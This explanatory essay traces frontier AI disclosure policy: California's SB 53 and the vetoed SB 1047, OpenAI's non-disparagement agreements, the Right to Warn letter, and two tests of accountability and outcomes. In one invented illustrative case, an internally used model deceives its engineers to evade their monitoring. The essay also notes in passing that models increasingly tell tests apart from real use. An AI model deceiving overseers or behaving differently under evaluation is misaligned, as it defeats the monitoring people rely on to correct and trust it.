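# Transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection in frontier AI policy: why lawyers and safety advocates both backed them, and what they have achieved

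## The three measures and what each group wants from them

Between 2024 and 2026, lawmakers in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union wrote rules for the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. These rules rely mainly on disclosure. Public transparency rules require a company to publish how it manages the dangers of its models. Incident reporting rules require it to tell a public authority when something goes wrong. Whistleblower protection bars a company from silencing or punishing employees who raise concerns. None of these measures requires a company to get permission before building or releasing a model.

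People who disagree sharply about AI have jointly supported the three measures. In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and their co-authors published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI transforms the world within a few years. The same month, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan published *AI as Normal Technology*, which argues that AI will change society gradually, as electricity and the internet did. Seven months later, these five and the researcher Nicholas Carlini described their shared views in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk. All six wanted the law to require developers to disclose their safety measures. They also wanted stronger whistleblower protection, and they wanted information about safety incidents to pass quickly from the companies to the public.

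The measures' supporters disagree about what AI law is for, as well as about forecasts. Lawyers focused on accountability ask who owes a duty to whom, who can demand an explanation, and what remedy follows a breach. Safety advocates focused on outcomes judge a policy by how much it lowers the chance or severity of large-scale harm. A measure can serve one aim without serving the other, so their shared support needs explaining.

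### What developers know and governments do not

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day, the kind that runs chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Capability is hard to measure in advance, so legislators use the computing power used in training as a stand-in. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, covers general-purpose models whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The text is in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws. The act calls a company that trains such a model a frontier developer, and it adds duties for those with annual revenue above $500 million.

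Frontier AI companies know things about their models that outsiders cannot easily find out. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists the training data, the safety problems that arose during development, and the results of internal tests. A university laboratory cannot rebuild a model to check, because training one costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and the cost has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. Companies have some good reasons for secrecy, such as protecting trade secrets and keeping models secure, but secrecy can also hide bad practice.

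The gap is widest for models that a company uses only in-house. Once a model is on the market, users complain about it, researchers test it, journalists write about it and competitors study it. Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that a model used only inside the company gets none of this outside scrutiny. Such a model may also have fewer safeguards and more access to the company's own code and computers. According to Bengio and colleagues, leading companies have internal systems more capable than those they offer to the public. The state gets information earlier in other dangerous industries. Kwon and Casper note that the US nuclear regulator has inspectors on site and that drug companies must submit detailed trial protocols before testing starts.

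A law that only gets information out of a company cannot reveal what the company does not know. Developers' own tests do not reliably find dangerous capabilities before release, and models have become more likely to tell a test from real use.

Governments therefore face what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma". Acting early risks entrenching rules that do not work, while waiting for proof leaves people exposed to harm. Disclosure appeals to governments in this position because it commits them to little and may provide the evidence for a better decision later.

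### Who tells what to whom

Public transparency requires developers to publish information that anyone can read. Under SB 53, the main documents are the frontier AI framework, in which a large developer states how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk, and the transparency report published with each new model. The developer writes both and may redact trade secrets and security details. A large developer that fails to publish, misleads readers about its compliance or departs from its own framework risks a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for that penalty.

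Incident reporting laws require a developer that discovers a listed type of event to notify a particular authority by a deadline. In California, the developer normally has 15 days to notify the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES); New York allows 72 hours. The California reports are exempt from the state's public records law, so citizens cannot request them. A large developer that does not report faces the same penalty as one that does not publish. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the governor commissioned, explains that a state would want these reports as well as published safety plans because even a perfectly designed safety policy will not prevent every serious harm, and somebody has to keep track of what goes wrong in practice.

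Whistleblower protection leaves employees to decide whether to disclose, and forbids the company to retaliate against them or use a contract to keep them quiet. Under SB 53, a protected disclosure can go to the Attorney General, a federal authority or someone inside the company with the power to act on it, and an employee can sue if the company punishes them for it. This protection supports transparency and incident reporting, which both rely on the company's own account of itself. An employee who knows that a published framework is false, or that an incident went unreported, may be the only person able to tell an outsider.

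### Two tendencies, and the people who have both

"Accountability-minded" and "outcome-minded" describe habits of reasoning rather than two camps, and many of the people who worked on these laws reason in both ways. Still, the two habits lead a reader to look for different things in the same document.

An accountability-minded lawyer reads a company's published framework as a promise and looks for sentences definite enough that a court could find the company had broken them. A safety advocate wants to know whether the safeguards would hold and whether a rival has adopted stronger ones. An incident report interests the lawyer as a dated record of what the company knew, which a later claim may depend on. The advocate values it as a warning, which is far less useful once the danger has passed.

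Arguments for whistleblower protection differ in the same way. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, credited SB 53 with protections for employees, including a secure channel for concerns, protection for internal reports and a notice of rights in the workplace. *The Closing Window* (2026) treats employees' rights only as a means, asking for whistleblower protection as one part of a system for tracking what AI can do. It argues that governments need to know, before anyone builds a catastrophically dangerous system, when to restrain AI development. Without such tracking, a company could train and release such a model before officials knew it existed.

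Nathan Calvin, a lawyer by training and a safety advocate by career, shows how far the two groups overlap. He is general counsel of Encode, an AI policy advocacy group, and holds law and public policy degrees from Stanford. The Berkman Klein Center's speaker profile, *Nathan Calvin*, calls him a central figure behind SB 53 and says he previously worked at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the lobbying arm of an organisation concerned with catastrophic risk. Encode also lists a biosecurity fellowship in his background.

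Some organisations also belong to both groups. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) is a think tank led largely by lawyers. It began at Harvard Law School in 2019 as the Legal Priorities Project. Its founders were lawyers who reasoned about outcomes, and they wanted to find the areas where legal research would do the most good. According to LawAI's *Practical legal analysis for AI policy*, they considered pandemic preparedness and institutional design, among other subjects, before settling on AI as the most pressing legal challenge. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026), two of the institute's staff, call governments' limited visibility into unreleased models a problem "as much about democratic governance as it is about safety".

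### What it takes to hold a company to account

"Accountability" is a vague term, so a test needs a precise definition. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens complained that the term had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions". His own definition is narrow and involves two parties, which he called the actor and the forum. The actor is obliged to describe what it did and give its reasons. The forum can question the actor and judge its answers, and the actor may then face consequences.

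Each part excludes something that often passes for accountability. A company that explains itself only when it chooses to is under no obligation. A press release has no forum, because nobody in particular has the job of questioning it. Consequences must be possible, though they need not follow. Bovens uses that possibility to distinguish being held to account from handing over information without commitment. He avoids the word "sanctions" because it sounds too formal. Many ombudsmen get people redress without being able to punish anyone, and bad publicity can end a career without any court.

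Transparency alone is therefore not enough for accountability. Bovens treats open information as a precondition of accountability because it may give a forum what it needs, but publication does not guarantee that any forum will examine the information. A frontier AI framework on a company website is only the first stage. It becomes part of an accountability relationship when a body such as the Attorney General can challenge its contents and seek a penalty. Incident reporting has a forum from the start, since the report goes to a particular office, but accountability also requires someone to follow up with questions. Whistleblower protection gives the forum a source of information other than the actor.

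Bovens was writing about public bodies in the European Union, so his account needs some care when the actor is a private company. Voters delegate power to ministers, who answer to them through parliament, but nobody delegated power to an AI developer in that way. His definition still applies, because it does not require the forum to be the actor's superior or employer. One of his standard examples of a forum is a court, which is neither.

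Bovens also found three reasons in the literature for valuing accountability. It supports democratic control, checks concentrated power, and helps organisations learn. The third reason comes close to the safety advocates' view. Feedback and the threat of consequences push organisations to find better ways of working, and because the process is public, others in the same position learn from it too. Bovens warned that an arrangement can do well by one of these standards and badly by another. For instance, rigorous checks against corruption can burden an agency with so much procedure that it does its job worse.

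### From a disclosure to a lower risk

Safety advocates have no single text comparable to Bovens's article, but their reasoning can be described as a chain of steps. Someone at the company has to notice the danger. The company or an employee then has to report it in enough detail to be useful, and the report has to reach someone with the authority and expertise to act while there is still time. That person's decision then has to change what the developer or someone else does.

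If any link fails, the risk is not reduced. Suppose, for illustration, that each of these five links has an independent 80 per cent chance of holding. The chance that all five hold is then 0.8^5, or about 33 per cent. A law that made companies pass on everything they noticed, but improved nothing else, would raise that only to 0.8^4, or about 41 per cent. A reader who cares about outcomes may therefore be unimpressed by a disclosure rule even if companies fully comply with it.

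Arnold and Llerena reason this way when they write that "information is only as valuable as the actions it informs". They worry that a report will end up with a state agency that has little authority, so that society bears the burden of reporting and gets little of the benefit. They also think incident reports can be useful without an emergency, because a record of real events can settle some disagreements about how dangerous AI is and prepare governments for the next case. This benefit is slower and harder to measure than a prevented accident, but it still requires somebody to read the reports and decide differently because of them.

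### Two tests and a late report

These two lines of thought give two tests for any disclosure measure. A measure passes the accountability test if it names who is responsible, lets an outside body demand answers, and leads to consequences. It passes the outcome test if it brings new information, in time, to someone able to act on it, and conduct changes as a result. The information must be new because telling an official what newspapers have already printed doesn't change any decisions.

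An invented case shows how the results can differ. On 1 March a large developer in California finds that a model it uses internally has been deceiving its engineers to evade their monitoring. The deception happened outside any test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, so it counts as a critical safety incident under SB 53 even though nobody is hurt. Engineers shut the model down the next day and repair the monitoring within a week. The report to Cal OES is due by 16 March, but the company's lawyers argue over whether the event qualifies, and the company doesn't file until 1 June. The Attorney General sues over the delay, the company has to explain the delay under questioning, and a court orders the company to pay $400,000.

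The case meets the accountability test because the law placed the duty on the company, an outside body demanded an explanation, and a penalty followed. It does not matter that the failure was contained and harmed nobody, because the company broke the law by staying silent after 16 March.

The same case fails the outcome test. The developer had fixed the fault long before June, so Cal OES had no danger to avert when it got the report. Other developers with similar monitoring might have used the news in March, but they did not get it then, and the June report did not reach them because it was confidential. A safety advocate could reply that the penalty will make companies report sooner next time, which is the learning effect that Bovens described. That effect would count only once later reports arrived sooner and somebody acted on them.

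In a different version of the story, an engineer telephones colleagues at two rival companies on 2 March. Both companies find the same weakness in their monitoring and repair it that week, but nobody files a report. This exchange of information passes the outcome test because the risk has fallen, but it fails the accountability test because no body with the power to question the company knows that anything happened.

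## 2021 to June 2025: how a divided field came to ask for the same information

In the early 2020s, people who wanted governments to regulate AI argued about which harms mattered. One side studied damage that AI systems were already doing, such as biased decisions, surveillance and the exploitation of workers who label training data. The other side feared that future systems could kill huge numbers of people or escape human control. Lawyers can worry about either kind of harm, so this split did not exactly match the one between lawyers and safety advocates. But legal accountability fits present harms more easily, because a lawsuit usually needs somebody who has already been hurt.

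### Present harms and catastrophic risks

In March 2021 the linguist Emily Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and two co-authors published *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper about the kind of language model that later powered chatbots. They warned that models trained on vast, poorly examined collections of text would repeat the prejudices in that text, and they urged developers to document their data. Gebru had already lost her job co-leading Google's AI ethics team in a dispute over the paper. She said Google had fired her, while the company said she had resigned.

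The people worried about catastrophe made their most public demand in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. If the companies would not stop, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. In May the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it.

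Bender, Gebru and their co-authors answered the pause letter within days. They thought talk of powerful digital minds distracted from the harm companies were already doing, and advertised those companies' products by exaggerating their abilities. They wanted governments to protect exploited workers and to make developers disclose their training data and the design of their models. Someone who expected a catastrophe within a few years would have thought these rules did not address the main danger.

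The two sets of demands overlapped even then. The pause letter also called for audits and for liability when AI causes harm. In *Frontier AI Regulation* (January 2024), Anderljung and Korinek asked governments for strong oversight and transparent reporting requirements for the most advanced systems. But the two sides wanted different information. A researcher studying bias needs the training data, while one worried about biological weapons needs the results of tests for dangerous capabilities. The two sides first united in opposing a contract that kept employees from discussing any of this information.

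### OpenAI's exit agreements

On 17 May 2024 Kelsey Piper, a reporter at Vox, revealed that OpenAI was asking departing staff to promise never to criticise the company. According to her articles, quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, a former employee could break the agreement just by admitting that it existed.

An exit letter and release form that OpenAI (2024) gave to one departing employee show how the arrangement worked. The company paid its staff partly in equity units. The letter told anyone with "vested" units, meaning units they had already earned, to sign a release within 60 days to keep them. By signing, the employee promised not to disparage the company to any third party, and to keep the terms secret forever from everyone except close family and professional advisers. The employee also gave up the right to sue over a long list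 of matters, including whistleblowing. Someone who broke these promises could have to return the equity and pay OpenAI's legal fees. Private arbitrators, rather than a court, would settle disputes.

The release did allow former employees to give information to state and federal agencies, but in 2024 no US agency was responsible for supervising frontier models. Someone who thought OpenAI was taking dangerous but lawful risks therefore had no obvious official to tell, and the contract made it expensive to tell the public.

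Departing employees stood to lose equity that could be worth millions of dollars, Gizmodo reported, and Vox found two cases in which they had only seven days to decide whether to sign. Daniel Kokotajlo, later a co-author of *AI 2027*, resigned in April 2024 after losing confidence that OpenAI would act responsibly as it approached human-level AI. According to *OpenAI Exodus*, an account of that spring's departures, he refused to sign even though his equity made up 85 per cent of his family's net worth.

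Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said he was embarrassed by the provision and had not known about it. Within days Vox published documents suggesting he should have known, since he and other senior executives had signed papers that let the company take back vested equity.

OpenAI reversed its position on 23 May. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported a message telling former employees that they would keep their vested units whether or not they had signed. The company also said it would drop the clause from future exit papers and release former staff from it, unless OpenAI had also agreed not to disparage them. Six days of press coverage brought this about, without a new law or a ruling from any regulator. But former employees still had to keep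 OpenAI's confidential information secret, and that could include the details an outsider would need to judge whether a criticism was right.

### The Right to Warn letter and the complaint to the SEC

On 4 June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven worked or had worked at OpenAI, and the other two at Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, including all four who were still at OpenAI. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter. Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor, represented the group without charge, according to that day's New York Times.

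The signatories listed risks from both sides of the older dispute, from deeper inequality and misinformation to human extinction. They argued that AI companies knew a lot about these risks, had only weak duties to tell governments and none to tell the public, and had financial reasons to avoid oversight. Employees were among the few people who could hold the companies to account until governments could supervise them. Ordinary whistleblower law offered little help because it mostly protects people who report illegal conduct, and many of the risks the signatories worried about did not involve breaking the law.

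The signatories asked companies to accept four principles. A company would not ban criticism about risk or punish it by withholding vested equity. It would set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with its board, with regulators and with an independent expert organisation. It would support open criticism, including in public, as long as employees protected trade secrets. It would not retaliate against people who published confidential information about risks after other channels had failed. The signatories accepted that once an adequate anonymous channel existed, employees should try it first. Until then, they wanted employees to remain free to raise concerns publicly.

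Companies could ignore these requests for voluntary promises. Other whistleblowers had a stronger legal basis for their complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator, which has rules against agreements that stop people reporting to it. On 1 July one or more anonymous whistleblowers wrote to the SEC's chair about a complaint against OpenAI. Law360's *SEC Urged To Investigate OpenAI For Anti-Whistleblower NDAs* reported that they alleged the company's non-disclosure agreements required employees to get its consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities. The agreements also allegedly barred staff from accepting the payments that the government offers to some whistleblowers. It was unclear whether these agreements were still in force. The exit release described above expressly allowed disclosures to agencies, so it does not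 by itself prove the first allegation, but it did ask employees to give up any money from claims that an agency pursued on their behalf.

Politicians of both parties took up the matter. Grassley (2024), a Republican senator who had campaigned against restrictive non-disclosure agreements for more than a decade, wrote to Altman on 1 August. A week later two Democrats, Warren and Trahan, also wrote to him. They asked about OpenAI's whistleblower protections and conflict-of-interest rules and, according to Orrick's *Congressmembers write to tech firm on its non-disparagement clauses* (2024), asked whether the federal government needed to intervene.

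The affair appealed to accountability-minded lawyers because it resembled cases they already knew, with a written contract drafted by a company, employees with money at stake and a regulator with a relevant rule. They could decide whether the contract was lawful without estimating the chance of human extinction. Whistleblower Network News' *Open Letter from OpenAI Employees Highlights Concerns Around Oversight and Whistleblower Protections* (2024) treated the Right to Warn letter much like a dispute in any other industry.

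Safety advocates cared about the dangers the contract might conceal. If a laboratory was close to building something dangerous, its staff would know first, and a clause that cost them millions if they spoke out could delay a warning. The whistleblowers joined the two concerns in their letter, quoted in Reuters' *OpenAI whistleblowers urge SEC to probe alleged restrictive NDAs* (2024), by giving the risks of irresponsible AI deployment as a reason to investigate an employment practice. The whistleblower law firm Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto likewise objected in a press release, *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024), that the contracts stopped employees raising concerns about "AI safety and corporate accountability".

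The affair removed one obstacle to employees warning about a particular model, though it had not produced such a warning. It also persuaded people who disagreed about how dangerous AI was that employees needed protection before anyone could tell who was right.

### SB 1047 and the veto

In February 2024, California State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a bill that went well beyond disclosure. The final version covered models that took more than $100 million and more than 10^26 operations to train. It addressed "critical harm", meaning mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, for instance from a biological weapon or a cyberattack on infrastructure.

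Before training such a model, a developer would have had to write a safety and security protocol, protect the model from theft and build in a way to shut it down completely. Before release, the developer would have had to test whether the model could cause or enable critical harm, take reasonable care to prevent that, and hold the model back if the risk remained unreasonable. An outside auditor would have checked compliance every year from 2026. The bill would also have required developers to report safety incidents to the Attorney General within 72 hours, and would have protected whistleblowers.

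Liability was the most disputed part. Under the bill, the Attorney General could sue if a developer's violation caused death or injury, or created an imminent threat to public safety. The penalty for a first violation could reach 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used for training, or $10 million for a model trained with $100 million of computing. For later violations it could reach 30 per cent. The bill also set a standard for how carefully developers had to act, so a developer that disclosed everything it knew could still be in violation.

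Bengio and Hinton supported the bill in a letter, quoted in *AI Policy Should Prioritize Visibility Into Trajectories*, that called it the "bare minimum for effective regulation". The same essay observed that many of the bill's supporters worked on AI safety, while opponents such as Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, often had ties to AI laboratories. OpenAI's leadership opposed the bill, as did Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, who argued that it would damage academic research and open-source software. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that eight Californian members of Congress wrote to Governor Newsom calling the bill's concerns "hypothetical", and that some technology executives called them science fiction. Critics also objected to a state regulating a national industry. Ro Khanna, one of the eight members of Congress, still preferred federal regulation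 in 2026. By then, Wiener and others were calling the veto a mistake.

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but he objected to how the bill determined which models to cover. Small, specialised models might turn out to be as dangerous as large ones, he wrote, so a law that selected models by size and cost could give the public a false sense of security. He also complained that the bill took no account of whether a model was used in a risky setting, and would impose strict standards on even basic functions if a large model performed them. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee later quoted his refusal to accept a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities".

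The objection about size did not last, since the thresholds in SB 53 also depend on computing power and revenue. The objection about evidence had more influence. Newsom wanted to know how fast AI was improving and what it could do before he accepted strict rules, but the companies with the best information were under little obligation to share it. People who wanted stricter rules and people who doubted they were necessary now both had a reason to ask for disclosure first.

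### What Ball and Kokotajlo could agree on

Dean Ball and Kokotajlo made this argument together in TIME's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024), published on 15 October 2024, two weeks after the veto. Ball, then a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, a free-market think tank, had opposed SB 1047, while Kokotajlo had supported it. They wrote that they still disagreed about the bill.

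Ball and Kokotajlo started from their uncertainty about AI. Forecasts ranged from a technology about as important as word processing to machines more capable than people, and neither felt able to rule out much of that range. Companies had also stopped publishing most of their leading research, so even experts might not know what the companies were building. An uninformed public could pass foolish laws or do nothing when a law was necessary. Ball feared the first mistake and Kokotajlo the second, so both had reason to want more information. They also argued that if only a few companies and officials knew about a system that could change the world, the imbalance of power would be incompatible with republican government.

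They proposed four measures, which companies could adopt voluntarily or governments could require:

- A laboratory would tell the public when it first observed a major new capability, without explaining how it had achieved it. A federal body could publish the news and keep the company's name secret.
- Developers would publish the goals and principles they train their models to follow, so that users could tell a fault from intended behaviour.
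- Developers would publish their "safety cases", meaning their arguments that a model will behave as intended or at least will not cause a catastrophe. They could redact sensitive details, and no regulator would have to approve the argument.
- The law would protect whistleblowers, with the last version of SB 1047 as a starting point.

The first measure went furthest, because it would have revealed capabilities while a model was still in development. Both authors compromised on the third. Under SB 1047, a developer whose safety argument failed might have been unable to release its model, whereas Ball and Kokotajlo would only have let outsiders read and criticise the argument. They called transparency "lower-downside" than other regulation and more likely to win wide support.

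Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues proposed in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) that developers report safety-critical information to governments, other companies and civil society. They expected this to help developers manage risks better and policymakers write more precise rules. In 2025, Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* described a growing coalition for transparency that included Bengio, Kokotajlo and Ball.

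### "Trust but verify"

After the veto, Newsom asked Fei-Fei Li and two other academic leaders, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes, to advise on what California should do instead. Their working group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* on 17 June 2025. The writers included Inioluwa Deborah Raji, known for her audits of bias in facial recognition. Bengio, Markus Anderljung and several law professors, including Lessig, reviewed the draft, as did Arvind Narayanan, who is sceptical that AI will cause a sudden catastrophe. The group did not endorse any bill but set out principles under the phrase "trust but verify".

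Drawing on an international scientific review, the group counted scams, biased outputs and breaches of privacy among the AI harms that already have clear evidence. Evidence on AI-enabled biological attacks and loss of control was growing but incomplete, and experts disagreed about whether large-scale harm was months or decades away. The group saw no need for governments to wait for proof. It pointed out that nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that one would do terrible damage. Officials can also learn from simulations, tests and the history of other industries. The group covered the harms that had divided the field since 2021 in one framework, and it treated the lack of evidence as a problem that policy could help to fix.

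The "trust" half of the phrase means relying on the developers' expertise, so officials do not have to design the safety tests themselves. But officials must be able to see what the companies are doing, and at the time they mostly could not. The group cited the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which graded 14 major developers on what they had made public. The average score was 47 per cent for information about risks, 31 per cent for measures to reduce them, and 15 per cent for the models' effects on society.

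A company that knows about a danger may have reasons to hide it, so outsiders have to check its claims. The group cited tobacco and oil as examples. Cigarette companies' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful while they told the public that the science was uncertain. Researchers at ExxonMobil made projections of global warming that later proved 63 to 83 per cent accurate, but the company publicly called such projections speculative. Both industries were eventually sued, and the tobacco lawsuits brought out the evidence, but only after decades of illness. The group said it was not accusing AI companies of the same motives. The comparison supports the narrower point that publication alone fails when the publisher can also mislead.

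To verify companies' claims, the group wanted evaluators independent of the developer. Outside researchers are more numerous and varied than a company's own testers, and they have no commercial reason to please it. But many companies' terms of service prohibited the necessary tests, so a researcher who found a flaw risked a ban or a lawsuit. More than 350 researchers and advocates had asked for legal protection against this in March 2024, and the group supported the idea. It also wanted protection for whistleblowers, and suggested that lawmakers cover more than reports of illegal conduct, because a company could release a model that violated its own safety policy without breaking any law. The Right to Warn signatories had complained of the same gap a year earlier.

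Finally, the group argued that disclosure would produce the evidence for later rules. If companies publish their safety practices, officials can judge whether the law should demand more. Incident reports can also reveal harms that nobody anticipated. The group recommended starting with a short, precise list of reportable events, because trivial reports had overwhelmed earlier systems in other industries. Officials would then revise the list based on the reports they received. Each report would go to the agencies that already had the power to address the problem, and problems that no agency could address would show where the state needed new powers.

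AI companies could accept this reasoning too. Anthropic's *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI* argued that disclosure could help policymakers decide whether further regulation was warranted. For a developer, a law that might lead to stricter rules later is easier to accept than one that imposes them now. The group also argued that companies could disclose much more at little cost, since they had already produced most of the information for their own use. A company with good practices might even benefit, because verified disclosures would reveal rivals' weaker practices and could reduce its risk of being sued.

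The working group acknowledged several problems. In other fields, people often fail to report even when the law requires it, as with some reactions to vaccines. Reading and investigating reports also takes staff. The federal government expected its system for reporting cyberattacks to cost billions of dollars over ten years, although the group thought the benefits would be far larger. Some scholars feared "transparency washing", in which companies publish a great deal without changing anything. The group answered that journalists, researchers and officials could use public information, and that governments should plan how they would act on it.

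A harder problem for the argument is that collecting evidence takes time. The group's own history of the internet describes how engineers built it for a small circle of trusted users and then found the security flaws hard to remove. In 1988 a graduate student's program infected 5 to 10 per cent of connected machines in a day, yet many of the weaknesses remained as the network became commercial. The group concluded that the chance to make good early rules does not last indefinitely. Collecting evidence first uses up some of that chance. If dangers grow faster than officials can read the reports and write a law, the evidence may only help explain a disaster after it has happened.

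Senator Scott Wiener adopted the argument three weeks after the working group reported. His bill, SB 53, was at that point about whistleblowers and a public computing service for researchers. On 9 July 2025, he announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* that the bill would also cover safety documents and incident reports.

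## What SB 53 requires and what was removed before it passed

Senator Wiener's bill changed considerably between July and September 2025. Governor Newsom signed the final version on 29 September, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The enacted text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), explains why lawmakers made a voluntary practice compulsory. They found that major developers already published safety frameworks, but that some did not report consistently or fully enough to protect the public.

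### Who has to comply

A company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts training a model for which it intends to use more than 10^26 operations. The count includes later refinements as well as the original training. If a company trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and then uses another 2 × 10^25 to refine it, the total is 1.1 × 10^26, so the law applies.

The $500 million threshold for large developers applies to the combined revenue of a company and its affiliates in the previous calendar year. Most duties concerning catastrophic risk apply only to large developers. A start-up could raise enough from investors to train a frontier model long before its revenue reached $500 million a year, and until then it would have only the lighter duties.

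Business groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, criticised the revenue test. They argued that a small company, such as the Chinese developer DeepSeek, can build a dangerous model, and pointed out that Newsom's own working group had cautioned against thresholds based on company size. Legislators wanted to spare smaller companies behind the frontier, and accepted that those companies might need a separate law later. The state's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to change the definitions, but only the Legislature can change them.

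| Duty | Who has it | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI framework | Large developers | The public, after redactions |
| Basic facts about each new model | All frontier developers | The public, after redactions |
| Summaries of each new model's risk assessments | Large developers | The public, after redactions |
| Summaries of risks from internal use | Large developers | Cal OES |
| Incident report within 15 days | All frontier developers | Cal OES |
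| Urgent warning within 24 hours | All frontier developers | A suitable public authority, such as the police |
| No false statements about catastrophic risk | All frontier developers | No document results |
| No false statements about following the framework | Large developers | No document results |

### What the public can read

A large developer's frontier AI framework must cover ten subjects, several of which concern the decision to use or release a model. The developer must explain which capabilities it considers potentially catastrophic, how it tests for them, what safeguards it then applies, and how it reviews those safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively in-house. It must also describe its use of outside assessors and recognised standards.

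The remaining subjects include protecting unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, responding to incidents, making sure staff follow the framework, and deciding when to update it. The developer must also explain how it manages risks from models it uses internally, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight.

The law doesn't specify how good any of this has to be. A developer chooses its own danger thresholds and safeguards, and the state can then hold it to what it wrote. The developer must review its framework at least once a year, and if it makes a material change, it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. Nobody outside the company has to approve the change, even if it weakens a safeguard.

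This arrangement gives developers a reason to be vague, because specific promises carry more legal risk. One company might promise to have two outside teams test whether each new model could help someone make biological weapons before releasing it, while another promises to "consider external testing where appropriate". If both release a model without outside tests, the first company has clearly broken its framework and the second probably hasn't. The Attorney General could sue a company whose framework skipped one of the ten subjects, but would find it harder to prove that a short, general answer broke the law.

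In the transparency report for a new model, every frontier developer must give the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, any general restrictions on its use, and the company's website and a way to contact it. None of this basic product information shows whether the model is dangerous. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took under its framework. It can include all this in a longer document, such as the "system cards" that several companies already publish.

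A company has to publish the report only when it releases a model to third parties, and giving outsiders access mainly for development or evaluation doesn't count as a release. A company could therefore use a powerful model internally for a year without publishing anything about it.

Developers that redact a published document must describe what they removed and why, as far as the reasons for the redaction allow, and keep the full text for five years. SB 1047 would have let the Attorney General ask for unredacted copies. SB 53 contains no such provision, so the full version may stay inside the company unless a lawsuit or some other legal power forces the company to disclose it.

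### What only officials can read

A large developer must send Cal OES a summary, but not the full text, of any assessment it makes of catastrophic risk from its internal use of frontier models. Summaries are due every three months, or on another "reasonable schedule" that the developer sets and reports to Cal OES in writing. Cal OES may give access only to staff who need the information.

For a safety advocate, this may be the most valuable disclosure in the law, because it is the only regular one that can cover a model before release. The state could learn of a danger from a summary while the company still had time to deal with it. But Cal OES is an emergency management agency, and someone there would have to understand the summary well enough to recognise a problem. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for the Assembly's floor vote, estimated that the law could cost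 the agency low millions of dollars a year, depending on how many staff it needed.

The 15-day deadline for reporting critical safety incidents applies to all frontier developers, whatever their revenue. The law limits these incidents to four types of event, most of which involve actual harm. A report needs only the date, a short description, the reasons the event qualifies and whether it involved internal use. The developer can amend the report if it learns more. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. That could be the police or another public safety agency, since Cal OES may not be best placed to respond.

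Members of the public can also report incidents. Cal OES must review reports from developers and may review those from the public. It can pass incident reports to the governor, the Legislature, other state agencies or the federal government, after considering the risks to trade secrets and security. From 2027 it must produce an annual report for the governor and the Legislature that combines the incidents and removes the companies' names.

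The law gives Cal OES no specific power to question a developer about a report or order it to change anything, so the agency is a weak forum in Bovens's sense. This limit also matters for the outcome test. If a report leaves out the detail an official needs to judge how serious the problem is, the official can only ask the developer to provide it voluntarily or refer the matter to someone with more authority.

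Cal OES may also adopt a rule that lets developers report under a federal system instead, if the federal requirements are about as strict as California's or stricter. Companies would avoid reporting the same event twice, but the state could know less, because the federal system doesn't have to send its reports to California.

### False statements and the $1 million limit

SB 53 bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their frameworks. The law exempts statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances, so a company that sincerely believed an absurd claim might still break the law.

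Unlike the other duties, this one produces no document for anyone to inspect, so enforcing it may depend on staff who speak up.

The civil penalty rises with the severity of the violation, up to $1 million. Only the Attorney General can sue for it, so someone injured by a model would have to rely on other laws, which SB 53 leaves in place.

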